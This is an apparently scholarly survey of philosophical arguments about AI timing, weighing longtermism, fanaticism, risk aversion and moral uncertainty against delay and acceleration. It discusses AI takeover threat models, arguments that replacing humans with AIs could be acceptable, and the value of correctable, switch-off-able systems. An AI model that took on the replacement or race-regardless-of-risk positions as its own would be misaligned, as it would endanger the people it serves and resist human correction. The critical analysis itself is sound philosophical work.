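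Barnett has a good reply to anyone who simply multiplies the risk from AI by 10²³. But it works only if a civilization of AI systems would be about as valuable as one that included humans. If the systems felt nothing or lived badly, the loss could still be astronomical, and Bostrom counts any permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential catastrophe. Barnett answers that nobody has shown why only biological brains would produce minds that matter. Even if he is right, a civilization that had killed its makers might not treat its own members well.

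He also makes a point that is harder to answer. Anyone who appeals to the far future to argue for delay has to show more than how large that future is. They have to show that delay would make it lastingly better, and wouldn't just postpone the same transfer of power to AI by a few years.

### The stakes-sensitivity argument

*Strong longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future, roughly a century or more from now, matter most in today's most important decisions. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, treats longtermism as a claim about which options are best. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, also defend a claim about what people ought to do, and they bridge the gap with this argument:

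1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint applies and any prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. Today's most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or which career a graduate chooses, meet these conditions.
3. So in those decisions one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

If the near-best options are also the ones that do most for the far future, then people ought to choose them. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) use stronger language in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, concluding that "we are morally required to take up these efforts".

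The argument is valid, and its first premise is modest, since it is compatible with torture always being wrong and with parents always being permitted to save their own child first. Greaves and MacAskill point out that in wartime people lose some of their usual prerogatives, such as buying luxuries, living with their families and even avoiding serious danger.

Charlotte Unruh rejects the premise because she thinks the duty to help others is limited. People must help often enough but may choose whom and how. Chappell, in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, replies with a case in which helping requires no sacrifice. Someone's finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. It would be indecent not to press it on the grounds that the rescue does nothing for music, the cause this person has chosen to support. In a variant of the case, a second button supports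 the arts, and only whichever button is pressed first has any effect. Some people may think it permissible to choose the arts over one life, but nobody could decently choose them over preventing a genocide.

The buttons are good evidence that prerogatives weaken as the stakes rise, but weaker evidence that people must choose a near-best option when doing so requires some sacrifice. Chappell adds that the "ought" in the premise needn't express a duty, since good people want to act well and not merely to avoid wrongdoing. In that sense the premise is very hard to deny, but the conclusion is then only a recommendation.

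For the second premise, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴. They assume that an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction has at least a 0.1% chance of happening this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On average, each $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives. The figure falls to a million lives if the expected number of future people is 10¹⁸, and to 100 lives if it is 10¹⁴. By comparison, $100 spent on mosquito nets saves about 0.025 lives.

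Donating and choosing a career rarely violate side-constraints, but AI policies might. A government that enforces a ban by violence, or a company that risks strangers' lives by launching a system, can't assume that the second premise applies to what it does.

### Whether small benefits add up to a duty

A driverless train is heading for an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop it, but this will make the passengers late. According to *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025), she must stop the train however many passengers it carries, even if their small delays add up to more harm than one death. One reason is that nobody suffers the sum of the delays. Philosophers who reject adding up harms in this way, which is called *aggregation*, compare people's claims one by one. Some allow smaller claims to combine against a larger one, but only if each is serious enough to compete with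 it.

Curran applies this to a philanthropist who can either save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster that would kill all 100 million people in a country. It would save 50 lives on average, while treatment would save 10. But treatment would take each patient from certain death to almost certain survival, and the research would improve each citizen's chance of survival by only one in 2 million. Curran notes that a passerby must cross a slightly dangerous road to save a choking child, which suggests that such a small risk is too small to weigh against a nearly certain death.

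If each citizen's risk were independent, the philanthropist could tell the patients that about 50 other people would die without the research. But the disaster would kill everyone or no one, so the research will almost certainly save nobody. Curran concludes that, on anti-aggregative views, the philanthropist must pay for the treatment even though the research has higher expected value.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would rule out too many familiar duties. A Briton who volunteered in the Second World War, or a citizen who votes, gives any one other person only a tiny benefit, yet at least some such acts are duties. They concede that neither the volunteer nor the voter abandons an identified person who is about to die. Heikkinen traces the conflict to the principle that high stakes override other considerations, and thinks longtermists would do better to argue against anti-aggregative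 views than to accommodate them.

Curran's objection weakens as the reduction in each person's risk grows. It is powerful against a donation that improves everyone's chances by one in many millions, but it has little force against a national policy that would lower each citizen's chance of dying in an AI disaster by one percentage point, since people reasonably make large sacrifices to avoid a 1% risk of death. But an advocate who could show that a policy would do this could defend it without appealing to the far future.

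### How much a duty can demand

If people had to choose near-best options, a rich society might have to spend most of its income on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill answer that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, no society is anywhere near it. That seems right, but it shows only that society ought to do more than it does now. They set out to prove that society ought to choose a near-best option, which could require much more.

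A different worry is that nobody knows what would help. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. Such people wouldn't have thought of hastening the scientific revolution and might have spread Christianity by force instead. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people have to decide using the evidence available and can reserve some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of. They also argue that some effects don't fade with time, because extinction is permanent and a system that gained control of the world might keep it for as long as civilization lasted.

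For mosquito nets to do more good than AI safety spending, several of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates would have to be far lower. For example, if there were 10¹⁴ future people and a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that chance, each $100 would save 0.001 lives. They find this combination of numbers unreasonable, but acknowledge that others may disagree.

This argument supports safety research fairly well, since such research seems likelier to make AI safer than more dangerous. It gives weaker support to any particular speed of AI development. Slowing down might give researchers time to prevent an AI takeover, or it might let an authoritarian state build superintelligence first and entrench its rule. Greaves and MacAskill count both AI takeover and entrenched authoritarian rule as lasting disasters. If a policy makes one less likely and the other more likely,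 a larger future raises the stakes of both without showing which risk is greater.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Maximizing expected value also leads to strange choices when the benefit is vast but the probability of getting it is tiny. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, you can save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it lets a large enough prize outweigh any certain benefit, however improbable the prize is.

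Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposes treating very small probabilities as zero and lets each person decide where to draw the line. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon drew it at one in 10,000, because a healthy 56-year-old man has that chance of dying within the day and doesn't worry about it. That threshold is too high for many purposes. A 35-mile bicycle ride carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet it still makes sense to wear a helmet.

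Requiring less than the best option has problems too. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. A donor who gives $10,000 therefore lowers it by one in 10 billion, and might be entitled to ignore so small an effect. But if so, each of the 100,000 donors needed to raise the $1 billion might be entitled to ignore it too.

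Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every way of avoiding fanaticism has serious drawbacks. Their argument starts with a certain benefit. Each step lowers the chance of winning by 1% of its current value and makes the prize ten times larger, so each gamble looks better than the one before. After about 2,750 steps the chance of winning is roughly one in a trillion, and if every gamble beats its predecessor, the last one beats the certain benefit. Anyone who rejects that result must say that, at some step, no prize, however large, could make up for a slightly smaller chance of winning.

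Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) raises another problem with rejecting fanaticism. For people who reject it, what they should do today may depend on how well people lived in ancient India, which they cannot change.

Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail, though they tentatively think the argument survives. While the theory remains unsettled, it would be hard to blame a donor who turned down a one-in-10-billion chance of saving a vast future in order to save someone's life now. National AI policy rarely depends on probabilities that small. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is thousands of times greater than the cyclist's risk.

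### How risk aversion can reverse the verdict

A decision theory can give bad outcomes more weight than expected value does without ignoring any probabilities. *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a birdwatcher who can visit either a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Every new species gives her the same pleasure. Expected value favors the gamble by 50 to 49, but it seems rational for her to choose the certain 49.

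Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* permits this choice. Roughly, a risk-averse person shrinks the probability of doing well before multiplying it by the benefit. In Pettigrew's main example, the person raises that probability to the power 1.5, so a 50% chance counts as about 35%, and the gamble is worth only as much as a guarantee of about 35 species.

Pettigrew applies the theory to a charity that lowers the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0.999%, making the other possible futures proportionally more likely. In the table, one unit of value is one year of an extremely happy life, and the last two columns show how much value the charity adds through each future.

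| Future | Value | Probability now | Added expected value | Added risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | +1,010 million | +5 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | +1 million | +1.5 million |
| Extinction | 10⁴ | 1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10 million | −15 million |
| **Total** | | | **about +1,000 million** | **about −9 million** |

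By ordinary expected value, the charity does enormous good. With the risk weighting, the chance of the long happy future counts as only about one in 32 million, while the chance of the miserable one counts as 1.5 in 10 million. By this measure the charity does harm, and a charity that brought about a painless extinction would do better than either this one or doing nothing. This result depends heavily on a guess about how likely the miserable future is. If its probability were one in 30 million instead of one in 10 million, preventing extinction would again be better.

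Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously on behalf of those who do. A climber leading a roped group up a dangerous slope should turn back if several of the others would want to, even if most would go on. He suggests the same holds for choices that affect future people, many of whom will be averse to risk.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) offer a more natural explanation: many people think the climber should turn back because they believe nobody should expose others to a significant risk of harm without their consent. They argue that the intuition gives little support to Pettigrew's principle, but don't claim that such a duty exists. They add that today's choices affect which people will exist and how cautious those people will be, so there may be no fixed set of attitudes to respect.

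Their practical objection is the strongest. Someone who fears a long miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarian rule, without hastening extinction. Any attempt to end humanity would probably involve war or disease, and might make a miserable future more likely. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew himself takes no position on whether to accept the conclusion or give up one of the premises.

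Pettigrew's model weakens the claim that society must adopt whatever policy most reduces the risk of extinction, though it does not establish a duty to hasten extinction. For example, a world government with complete control over computing might reduce the risk of extinction but make permanent tyranny more likely. A risk-averse person could reject such a government for that reason, even if it had the highest expected value.

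### Whether society must replace human drivers

Driverless cars are a better test of whether the best option is also the required one, because their benefits are large, near-term and measurable. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in American cities, had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles.

The case for self-driving cars avoids most of the difficulties with the far future, because it doesn't require guesses about the next million years or rely on a one-in-a-billion chance. Aggregation also matters less. At present rates, about one American in 100 will eventually die in a road crash, so safer cars could give each person a substantial benefit. If society always had to choose the best option, it might have to replace human drivers as fast as it could.

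In *When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued that it is wrong to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers. Once the cars pose less risk to third parties, they argued, human driving should be illegal, because a human driver is then the moral equivalent of a drunk robot. No regulator would let a company sell a robot driver that crashed five times as often as its rivals.

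Sparrow and Howard's argument appeals to the danger that drivers impose on other people, so it doesn't require maximizing consequentialism. Someone can have a duty not to endanger others without having a duty to do as much good as possible. That makes their moral premise much easier to accept. But how much risk people may impose also depends on how hard it is for them to avoid it. Staying sober is a very small burden on a driver. Giving up driving might be a small burden in central Phoenix, where a driverless taxi can arrive in minutes, but it would be a large one on a farm that no such taxi serves. Waymo's figure also comes from the places where its cars operate, so it is weaker evidence about remote mountain roads.

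In *Automated Cars Meet Human Drivers* (2020), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids propose an alternative to banning human driving. They argue that once automated cars are much safer than ordinary ones, people will have a duty either to use them or to take extra precautions when driving themselves, such as accepting alcohol locks and speed limiters. Alcohol and speeding each play a part in about three in ten American road deaths, so these devices could save many lives, though probably fewer than full automation would. Whether they would make human driving safe enough is a moral question that crash statistics alone can't answer.

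The data do support some narrower requirements. A city that kept driverless taxis off its streets only to protect taxi drivers' incomes would owe injured pedestrians an explanation, since it could protect those incomes in other ways. Where driverless taxis are cheap and common, a government may also have to revoke dangerous drivers' licenses sooner, because those drivers could still get around. But a careful driver with no good alternative doesn't act wrongly by continuing to drive.

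## What is required when moral theories disagree

Two people could agree on every fact about an AI system, including how many lives it would save and how likely it was to kill everyone, and still disagree about whether society must launch it. One might count only people who already exist, while the other also counts people who may exist later. Uncertainty about which basic moral principles are right, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts, is called *moral uncertainty*. A single person can have it too. For example, a minister may think that only existing people count but that there is a 40% chance she is wrong.

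According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden deny that such doubt affects what anyone ought to do. They think that what people ought to do depends on their evidence about the facts and on the true moral principles, whatever they believe those principles to be. Harman argues that moral ignorance would otherwise be an excuse, so that a slaveholder who sincerely thought slavery permissible could not be blamed. That is a good reason to deny that sincerity makes an act right. But the minister has to decide without knowing which principles are true, so she still needs a sensible way to do it.

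### Three procedures

Suppose the minister can launch a powerful system now, delay it for two years or delay it for twenty. During a delay, people die whom the system's medicines would have saved, but human extinction becomes less likely, and the first two years reduce that risk the most. She thinks there is a 60% chance that a person-affecting view is right, on which only existing people count, and a 40% chance that an impersonal view is right, on which future people count too. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

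| Option | Person-affecting view (60%) | Impersonal view (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 0 |
| Delay two years | 90 | 70 |
| Delay twenty years | 0 | 100 |

The simplest procedure is to follow the theory one finds most credible, which Ted Lockhart called "My Favorite Theory". Under this procedure, the minister launches now, although a two-year delay is nearly as good on her favorite theory and far better on the other. The answer also depends on how she counts theories. If her 60% confidence in the person-affecting view is split evenly between two versions of it, one of which gives priority to the worst off, each gets only 30%. The impersonal view becomes her favorite, and she must delay for twenty years, though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. Johan Gustafsson once defended this procedure but gave it up in 2022 after finding that it can recommend a series of choices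 that is worse than another available series on every theory the person takes seriously.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, treat moral doubt like doubt about the facts. An option's *choiceworthiness* is the overall strength of the reasons for choosing it, and they recommend *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*. The minister multiplies each theory's score by her confidence in the theory and adds the results:

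- launch now: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60
- delay two years: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82
- delay twenty years: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40

She should delay for two years. Neither theory ranks that option first, but, like Jill's safe drug, it isn't terrible on either theory. MacAskill and Ord (2018) had already argued in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that this procedure is better than following a favorite theory. Its main problem is that it adds scores from different theories, which may not share a scale.

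A *moral parliament*, which Bostrom proposed in 2009 after work with Toby Ord, avoids adding the scores. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes. This prevents the larger party from simply outvoting the smaller one. If the minister's delegates make no deal, there is a 60% chance of a launch now and a 40% chance of a twenty-year delay. Each on their own scale, the person-affecting delegates value that gamble at 60 and the impersonal delegates value it at 40. They value a two-year delay at 90 and 70, so both parties agree to it.

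But the rules of bargaining affect the result, and no moral theory supplies them. If a simple majority decided whenever talks failed, the person-affecting delegates could be sure of 100 and would have no reason to accept 90. Compromise also requires something that can be divided. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss donors who split their giving among causes in proportion to their confidence in the theories behind them, as philanthropists already do with billions of dollars. A government can't split the decision whether to launch a superintelligence in this way.

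### Comparing stakes across theories

In the minister's table, a point on one theory is worth a point on the other. Suppose instead that a point on the impersonal view is worth *k* points on the person-affecting view. Launching still scores 60, a two-year delay scores 54 + 28*k*, and a twenty-year delay scores 40*k*. The two-year delay scores highest only if *k* is between about 0.2 and 4.5. Below that range she should launch now, and above it she should wait twenty years. Disagreement about *k* can therefore matter as much as disagreement about the danger.

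One way to set the rate is to find something the theories value equally. Both of the minister's theories count the life of an existing person, so she could use that as her unit. But the impersonal view then dominates. Barnett rejected a ten-year delay that would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but lose nearly a billion lives. If there would otherwise be 10²⁴ future people, and extinction would leave nothing of value behind, that percentage point is worth 10²² lives. The minister would have to accept the delay if she gave the impersonal view more than about a one-in-10-trillion chance of being right. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, observes that the procedure is prone to fanaticism because it relies on expected value. Some pairs of theories also have no shared unit. A utilitarian adds up well-being, while a Kantian may forbid using a person merely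 as a means, and neither theory provides a way to convert one into the other.

Lockhart suggested giving each theory an equal range, so that the gap between the best and worst available options is the same size on every theory. The minister's table already does this. But suppose someone adds a fourth option, never building the system, which scores −900 on the person-affecting view and 50 on the impersonal one. Rescaling the person-affecting scores to run from 0 to 100 gives launching 100, the two-year delay 99, the twenty-year delay 90 and never building 0. The expected scores become 60, 87.4, 94 and 20. The minister should now wait twenty years instead of two, because of an option she was never going to choose. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would equalize the variance of each theory's scores over all possible options instead of their range over the available ones. This stops a newly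 available option from changing the answer, but somebody has to decide how to count all possible options.

An advocate who says that moral uncertainty requires a particular AI policy therefore has to defend an exchange rate or a set of bargaining rules, and there is no settled view on either.

### When one theory forbids what another allows

In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd imagine that a runaway trolley will kill five strangers unless you stop it by putting your legs in its path. Common-sense morality permits this but doesn't require it. On a more demanding theory, such as Peter Singer's utilitarianism, refusing is seriously wrong. Only rescuing the five is permissible on both theories, so it may seem that you should take the morally safer option and lose your legs.

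Catholic theologians had a similar dispute in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists held that people must avoid any act with even a small chance of being wrong. The more permissive Jesuits held, for instance, that people may do something if the principle permitting it is at least as probable as the one forbidding it.

If the Jansenists were right, everyone would always have to follow the most demanding theory they took at all seriously. Someone who was 95% sure that she may spend her salary on herself would have to give most of it away because of her 5% doubt. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness also leaves almost no freedom to choose, because it permits more than one option only when several tie for first place. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, object that the dominant approaches demand too much and leave no room for supererogation. Barry and Tomlin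 (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and permissibility*, propose choosing between *sets* of options instead of single acts. In the trolley case, you would compare being free to rescue or not with being required to rescue, and being free to choose could rank higher if you were confident enough in common-sense morality.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd's own solution uses the distinction between requiring and justifying reasons. They suppose that common-sense morality gives refusing a justifying strength of 10, because your legs are yours, while Singer's theory gives it only ½. Both theories give rescuing five people a requiring strength of 5. If you think the theories equally likely, the expected justifying strength of refusing is (10 + ½) ÷ 2 = 5.25, which is more than 5, so you may refuse. With eight people on the track, the requiring strength would be 8, and you would have to rescue them. Moral uncertainty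 can therefore create a requirement, but only when enough is at stake.

Their solution has an unwelcome result, as they acknowledge. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that nothing justifies an act you have strong reason to avoid. If you give the remaining 0.1% to a theory that enormously justifies the act, it counts as permissible. One of their examples is a theory on which creating happy people is never required but can justify a great deal. An AI developer could use such a theory to excuse almost any risk by pointing to the happy lives that AI might make possible.

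The objection about lost options is weaker for governments than for people in trolley cases, because a government has no body of its own to protect. If one credible theory forbids a launch and another merely permits it, a minister has good reason not to launch. But decisions about when to launch AI rarely have this structure. On some person-affecting theories, a long delay that lets sick people die is as wrong as a reckless launch is on other theories. Every option then risks wrongdoing, so telling the minister to avoid that risk doesn't help.

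### Whether the case for delay favors humans over AIs

Many advocates of delay believe that utilitarianism clearly supports delay, because delay makes extinction less likely and extinction would destroy nearly all future value. If Barnett is right that AIs could build a civilization of their own after a takeover, the argument also requires the premise that this civilization would be worth much less than a human one. Advocates of delay seldom defend that premise, so Barnett suspects that they simply prefer the human species, which he calls speciesism.

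Barnett compares replacement by AIs to each human generation dying and making way for the next. He also suggests rereading the arguments with "North American values" in place of "human values" to see whether they still seem impartial. He accepts that a utilitarian case for delay is possible, but someone making it would have to show, for example, that AIs would probably suffer, lack consciousness, or care less about well-being than humans do. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly accepts that work on aligning AI would be valuable if it made future beings more likely to be conscious, but says that someone has to show that it would.

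Barnett has already addressed the obvious reply that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, whereas a new generation doesn't kill the old one. He weighs those deaths against the lives that faster progress could save. People who think killing is worse than letting die will weigh these differently, but their argument is then no longer utilitarian, so they concede his main point.

A better reply is to challenge Barnett's claim that, because we know so little, an AI civilization is as likely to be better than ours as worse. A misaligned AI would pursue whatever goals its training produced, and most possible goals have little to do with anyone's well-being, including that of AIs. Humans care about happiness at least some of the time, and a civilization that tries to produce happiness will probably produce more of it than one that doesn't. Barnett can answer that satisfying the AIs' own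 preferences may be valuable whatever those preferences are, and that nobody has good evidence about what advanced AIs will want. A utilitarian who values only pleasure would not accept the first answer.

Another reason for delay doesn't depend on knowing which civilization would be better. If AIs kill everyone, nobody can undo it, whereas humans who survive can still make room for AIs if they later discover that AIs live better lives. The strength of this reason depends on how much one trusts people to use the time to find out.

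Barnett is right that the standard argument lacks a premise and that this premise needs evidence. But the premise can be quite modest. If an AI civilization would on average be worth 90% as much as a human one, the loss from human extinction would still equal a tenth of an astronomical number of lives. For a utilitarian, the conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on which civilization would be better, and the case for humans is plausible but far from secure.

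### Whether utilitarians endanger humanity

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sees the danger in utilitarianism, the theory that Barnett accuses others of misapplying. In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), he argues that many AI developers lean toward utilitarianism and might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. He relies on Robert Nozick's idea of a *utility monster*, a being that gets so much more well-being from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian must give it everything. If AIs could become such beings, utilitarianism would favor replacing humans with them.

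Some philosophers accept such a conclusion. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that if we could create artificial creatures with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free the planet's resources for them. Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem entirely. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that even if nobody violated anyone's rights, AIs with greater needs could have stronger claims to state aid and natural resources, leaving less for humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025) finds that three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AIs contain principles that could radically demote human interests.

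Hendrycks's claim about what developers might do needs separate evidence. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to openparliament.ca. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, reports that Google's cofounder Larry Page fell out with Elon Musk over whether human extinction was an acceptable consequence. These remarks show that some people hold such views, but not that many do or that they hold them because of utilitarianism. Krueger also mentioned money and the belief that somebody else will build AI anyway, and these can explain a race without any moral theory. Utilitarians also have reasons for caution, since a misaligned AI is unlikely to fill the universe with bliss.

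Critics also object that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as a refutation. Slaveholders would have found impartiality unwelcome too, and they were wrong. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because slaveholders had to give up an unjust power, while under Shiller's argument people would have to give up having descendants. Still, Hendrycks needs an alternative, and he proposed one in *Eigenism* (2026). On this theory, an agent multiplies each being's well-being by its connectedness to the agent and adds up the results. A blissful AI with a well-being of 1,000 and a connectedness of 0.001 would count for 1, while the agent's daughter, with a well-being of 50 and a connectedness of 0.5, would count for 25.

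This protects humans from distant utility monsters. But *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that the theory divides a fixed amount of concern among identical copies, so creating 100,000 more copies of someone being tortured would hardly make things worse if many copies already existed.

People can also resist replacement by AIs without adopting Hendrycks's theory. A developer who gives utilitarianism only a 10% chance of being true might still risk human extinction if she maximizes expected choiceworthiness on a scale where blissful AIs are worth trillions of human lives. If she used a moral parliament instead, the 90% of delegates representing other theories could vote against taking that risk. The danger Hendrycks describes therefore comes partly from utilitarianism and partly from a decision rule that lets the theory assigning the largest values outweigh the others.

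### Not knowing which goals to give AI

Another argument for a ban starts from moral uncertainty itself. Developers may learn to make AI do what its operators intend, but that won't tell anyone what the operators *should* intend. In outline:

1. A powerful AI will pursue its goals so effectively that a small moral error in them could become a catastrophe.
2. Nobody knows which goals are the right ones.
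3. Nobody may give a powerful AI goals without knowing that they are right.
4. So nobody may build powerful AI until moral philosophy has answered the question.

The second premise is hard to deny. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) considers a further reason for doubt: evolution shaped human values and may not have shaped them to be true.

The third premise is too strong. Parents raise children and countries adopt constitutions without knowing the correct moral theory, and doing nothing also relies on a moral view, that the people who die waiting matter less than the danger. If philosophers have to agree first, the ban may never end. There are also ways to act well without knowing which theory is true. Hendrycks's textbook, as quoted in Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, recommends that AI systems represent moral uncertainty so that they don't act overconfidently. Developers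 could also build systems that people can correct or switch off, which would make moral errors easier to repair, though the people in control could still have bad aims.

However, a superintelligence might enforce its first instructions forever, whereas constitutions can be amended. The third premise is much more plausible when restricted to cases like that: nobody may impose a goal on the whole world *permanently* without very good reason to think it right. This narrower argument rules out building a system that would permanently settle humanity's future, whether for itself or for whoever controls it, but it doesn't rule out every powerful AI. Anyone who wants to ban them all has to show that none could be kept correctable.

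### Required on every credible theory

If every credible moral theory requires the same policy, the disputes about exchange rates and bargaining don't affect the choice. My Favorite Theory, expected choiceworthiness, the moral parliament, and Kaczmarek and Lloyd's rule would all select that policy. Someone who doesn't know which theory is true can have no stronger grounds for saying that society must adopt it.

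*Existential risk as common cause* argues that people with different values can agree that reducing the risk of extinction is good. The extinction of life would destroy anything that someone thinks good in itself, such as beauty, friendship or adventure, and prevent any more of it. The argument works for a great many values, but it doesn't show that anyone must make a given sacrifice to reduce the risk. It also concerns the end of all life, and Barnett would point out that an AI takeover might leave plenty of beauty and adventure behind.

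A few moral theories disagree with the rest even about whether the end of all life would be bad. Qureshi and Wiblin discuss arguments that human extinction could be desirable, based either on the suffering that people inflict on animals or on negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering over creating happiness. Their guest still thinks that extinction would be very bad. An advocate could say that the theories that disagree are not credible, but needs a reason other than their disagreement. Otherwise, the claim that all credible theories agree is true only by definition.

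Most AI policies fail this test. Some person-affecting theories forbid a long moratorium, and impersonal theories usually forbid racing ahead. Even a rule against launching an AI that is more likely than not to kill everyone lacks unanimous support, because on Bostrom's simplest person-affecting model such a launch can still be better than never launching.

A brief test before launch is much easier to justify across moral theories. About 60 million people die each year, or a little over a million a week. Even if a new system would prevent all of those deaths, a week's delay for testing would mean the deaths of about one in 7,000 of the 8 billion people alive. Someone who counts only existing people should therefore still want the test if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 7,000. An impersonal theory supports the test more strongly, and a theory of rights forbids exposing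 people to danger without taking basic care. Even Shiller would want to know whether the new creatures had good lives.

How to run the test is more controversial. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain. To make her safe, a company deceives her about whether she has escaped, erases her memory and makes her anxious whenever she thinks the wrong thoughts. Relying on ordinary moral judgments instead of any one theory, they describe ten ways this treatment may wrong her. They conclude that developers should delay creating systems like her until they can resolve these problems. So on theories that give AIs moral standing, a test required to protect humans may be forbidden because of how it treats the system. Developers could avoid this conflict by finding a gentler test or not building the system.

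The agreement also weakens as the test gets longer. By the same calculation, a year of testing would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to satisfy someone who counts only existing people. An impersonal theory would require a year of testing even if it lowered the chance by far less.

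## The argument that superintelligence must be built soon

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, many people would die for each day of delay, and some people conclude that society must not delay. Andreessen said so in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if somebody prevented the AI that would have averted them.

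With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. About 170,000 people die every day.
2. Superintelligence would prevent most such deaths.
3. Nothing else would prevent them as soon.
4. So each day of delay costs many thousands of lives.
5. Nobody may let so many people die without a weightier reason.
6. The danger of superintelligence is not a weightier reason.
7. So society must not delay.

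Defenders of speed in 2026 make more guarded claims. wolajacy argues that now may be the best chance humanity will ever get. A commenter on Bostrom's "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" comes closer to Andreessen, saying that rules that delay medical progress would gravely harm billions of people. But the commenter admits that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Bostrom gives the most detailed treatment of the sixth line, and he doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to hurry.

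### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average, since 1 ÷ 0.0007 is about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

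(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. That is well below the first limit and well above the second. At a 50% risk, launching is better than never launching only if success would let people live more than another 80 years, twice what they have left now. So the argument depends heavily on how much medicine would improve.

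### How long to wait

Few people want to wait forever, so Bostrom next asks what delay is best if safety work steadily lowers the risk. Each year of waiting makes the eventual launch safer, but some people die before it happens. His formula implies that one should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives about 19%.

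| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch when the risk is about | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

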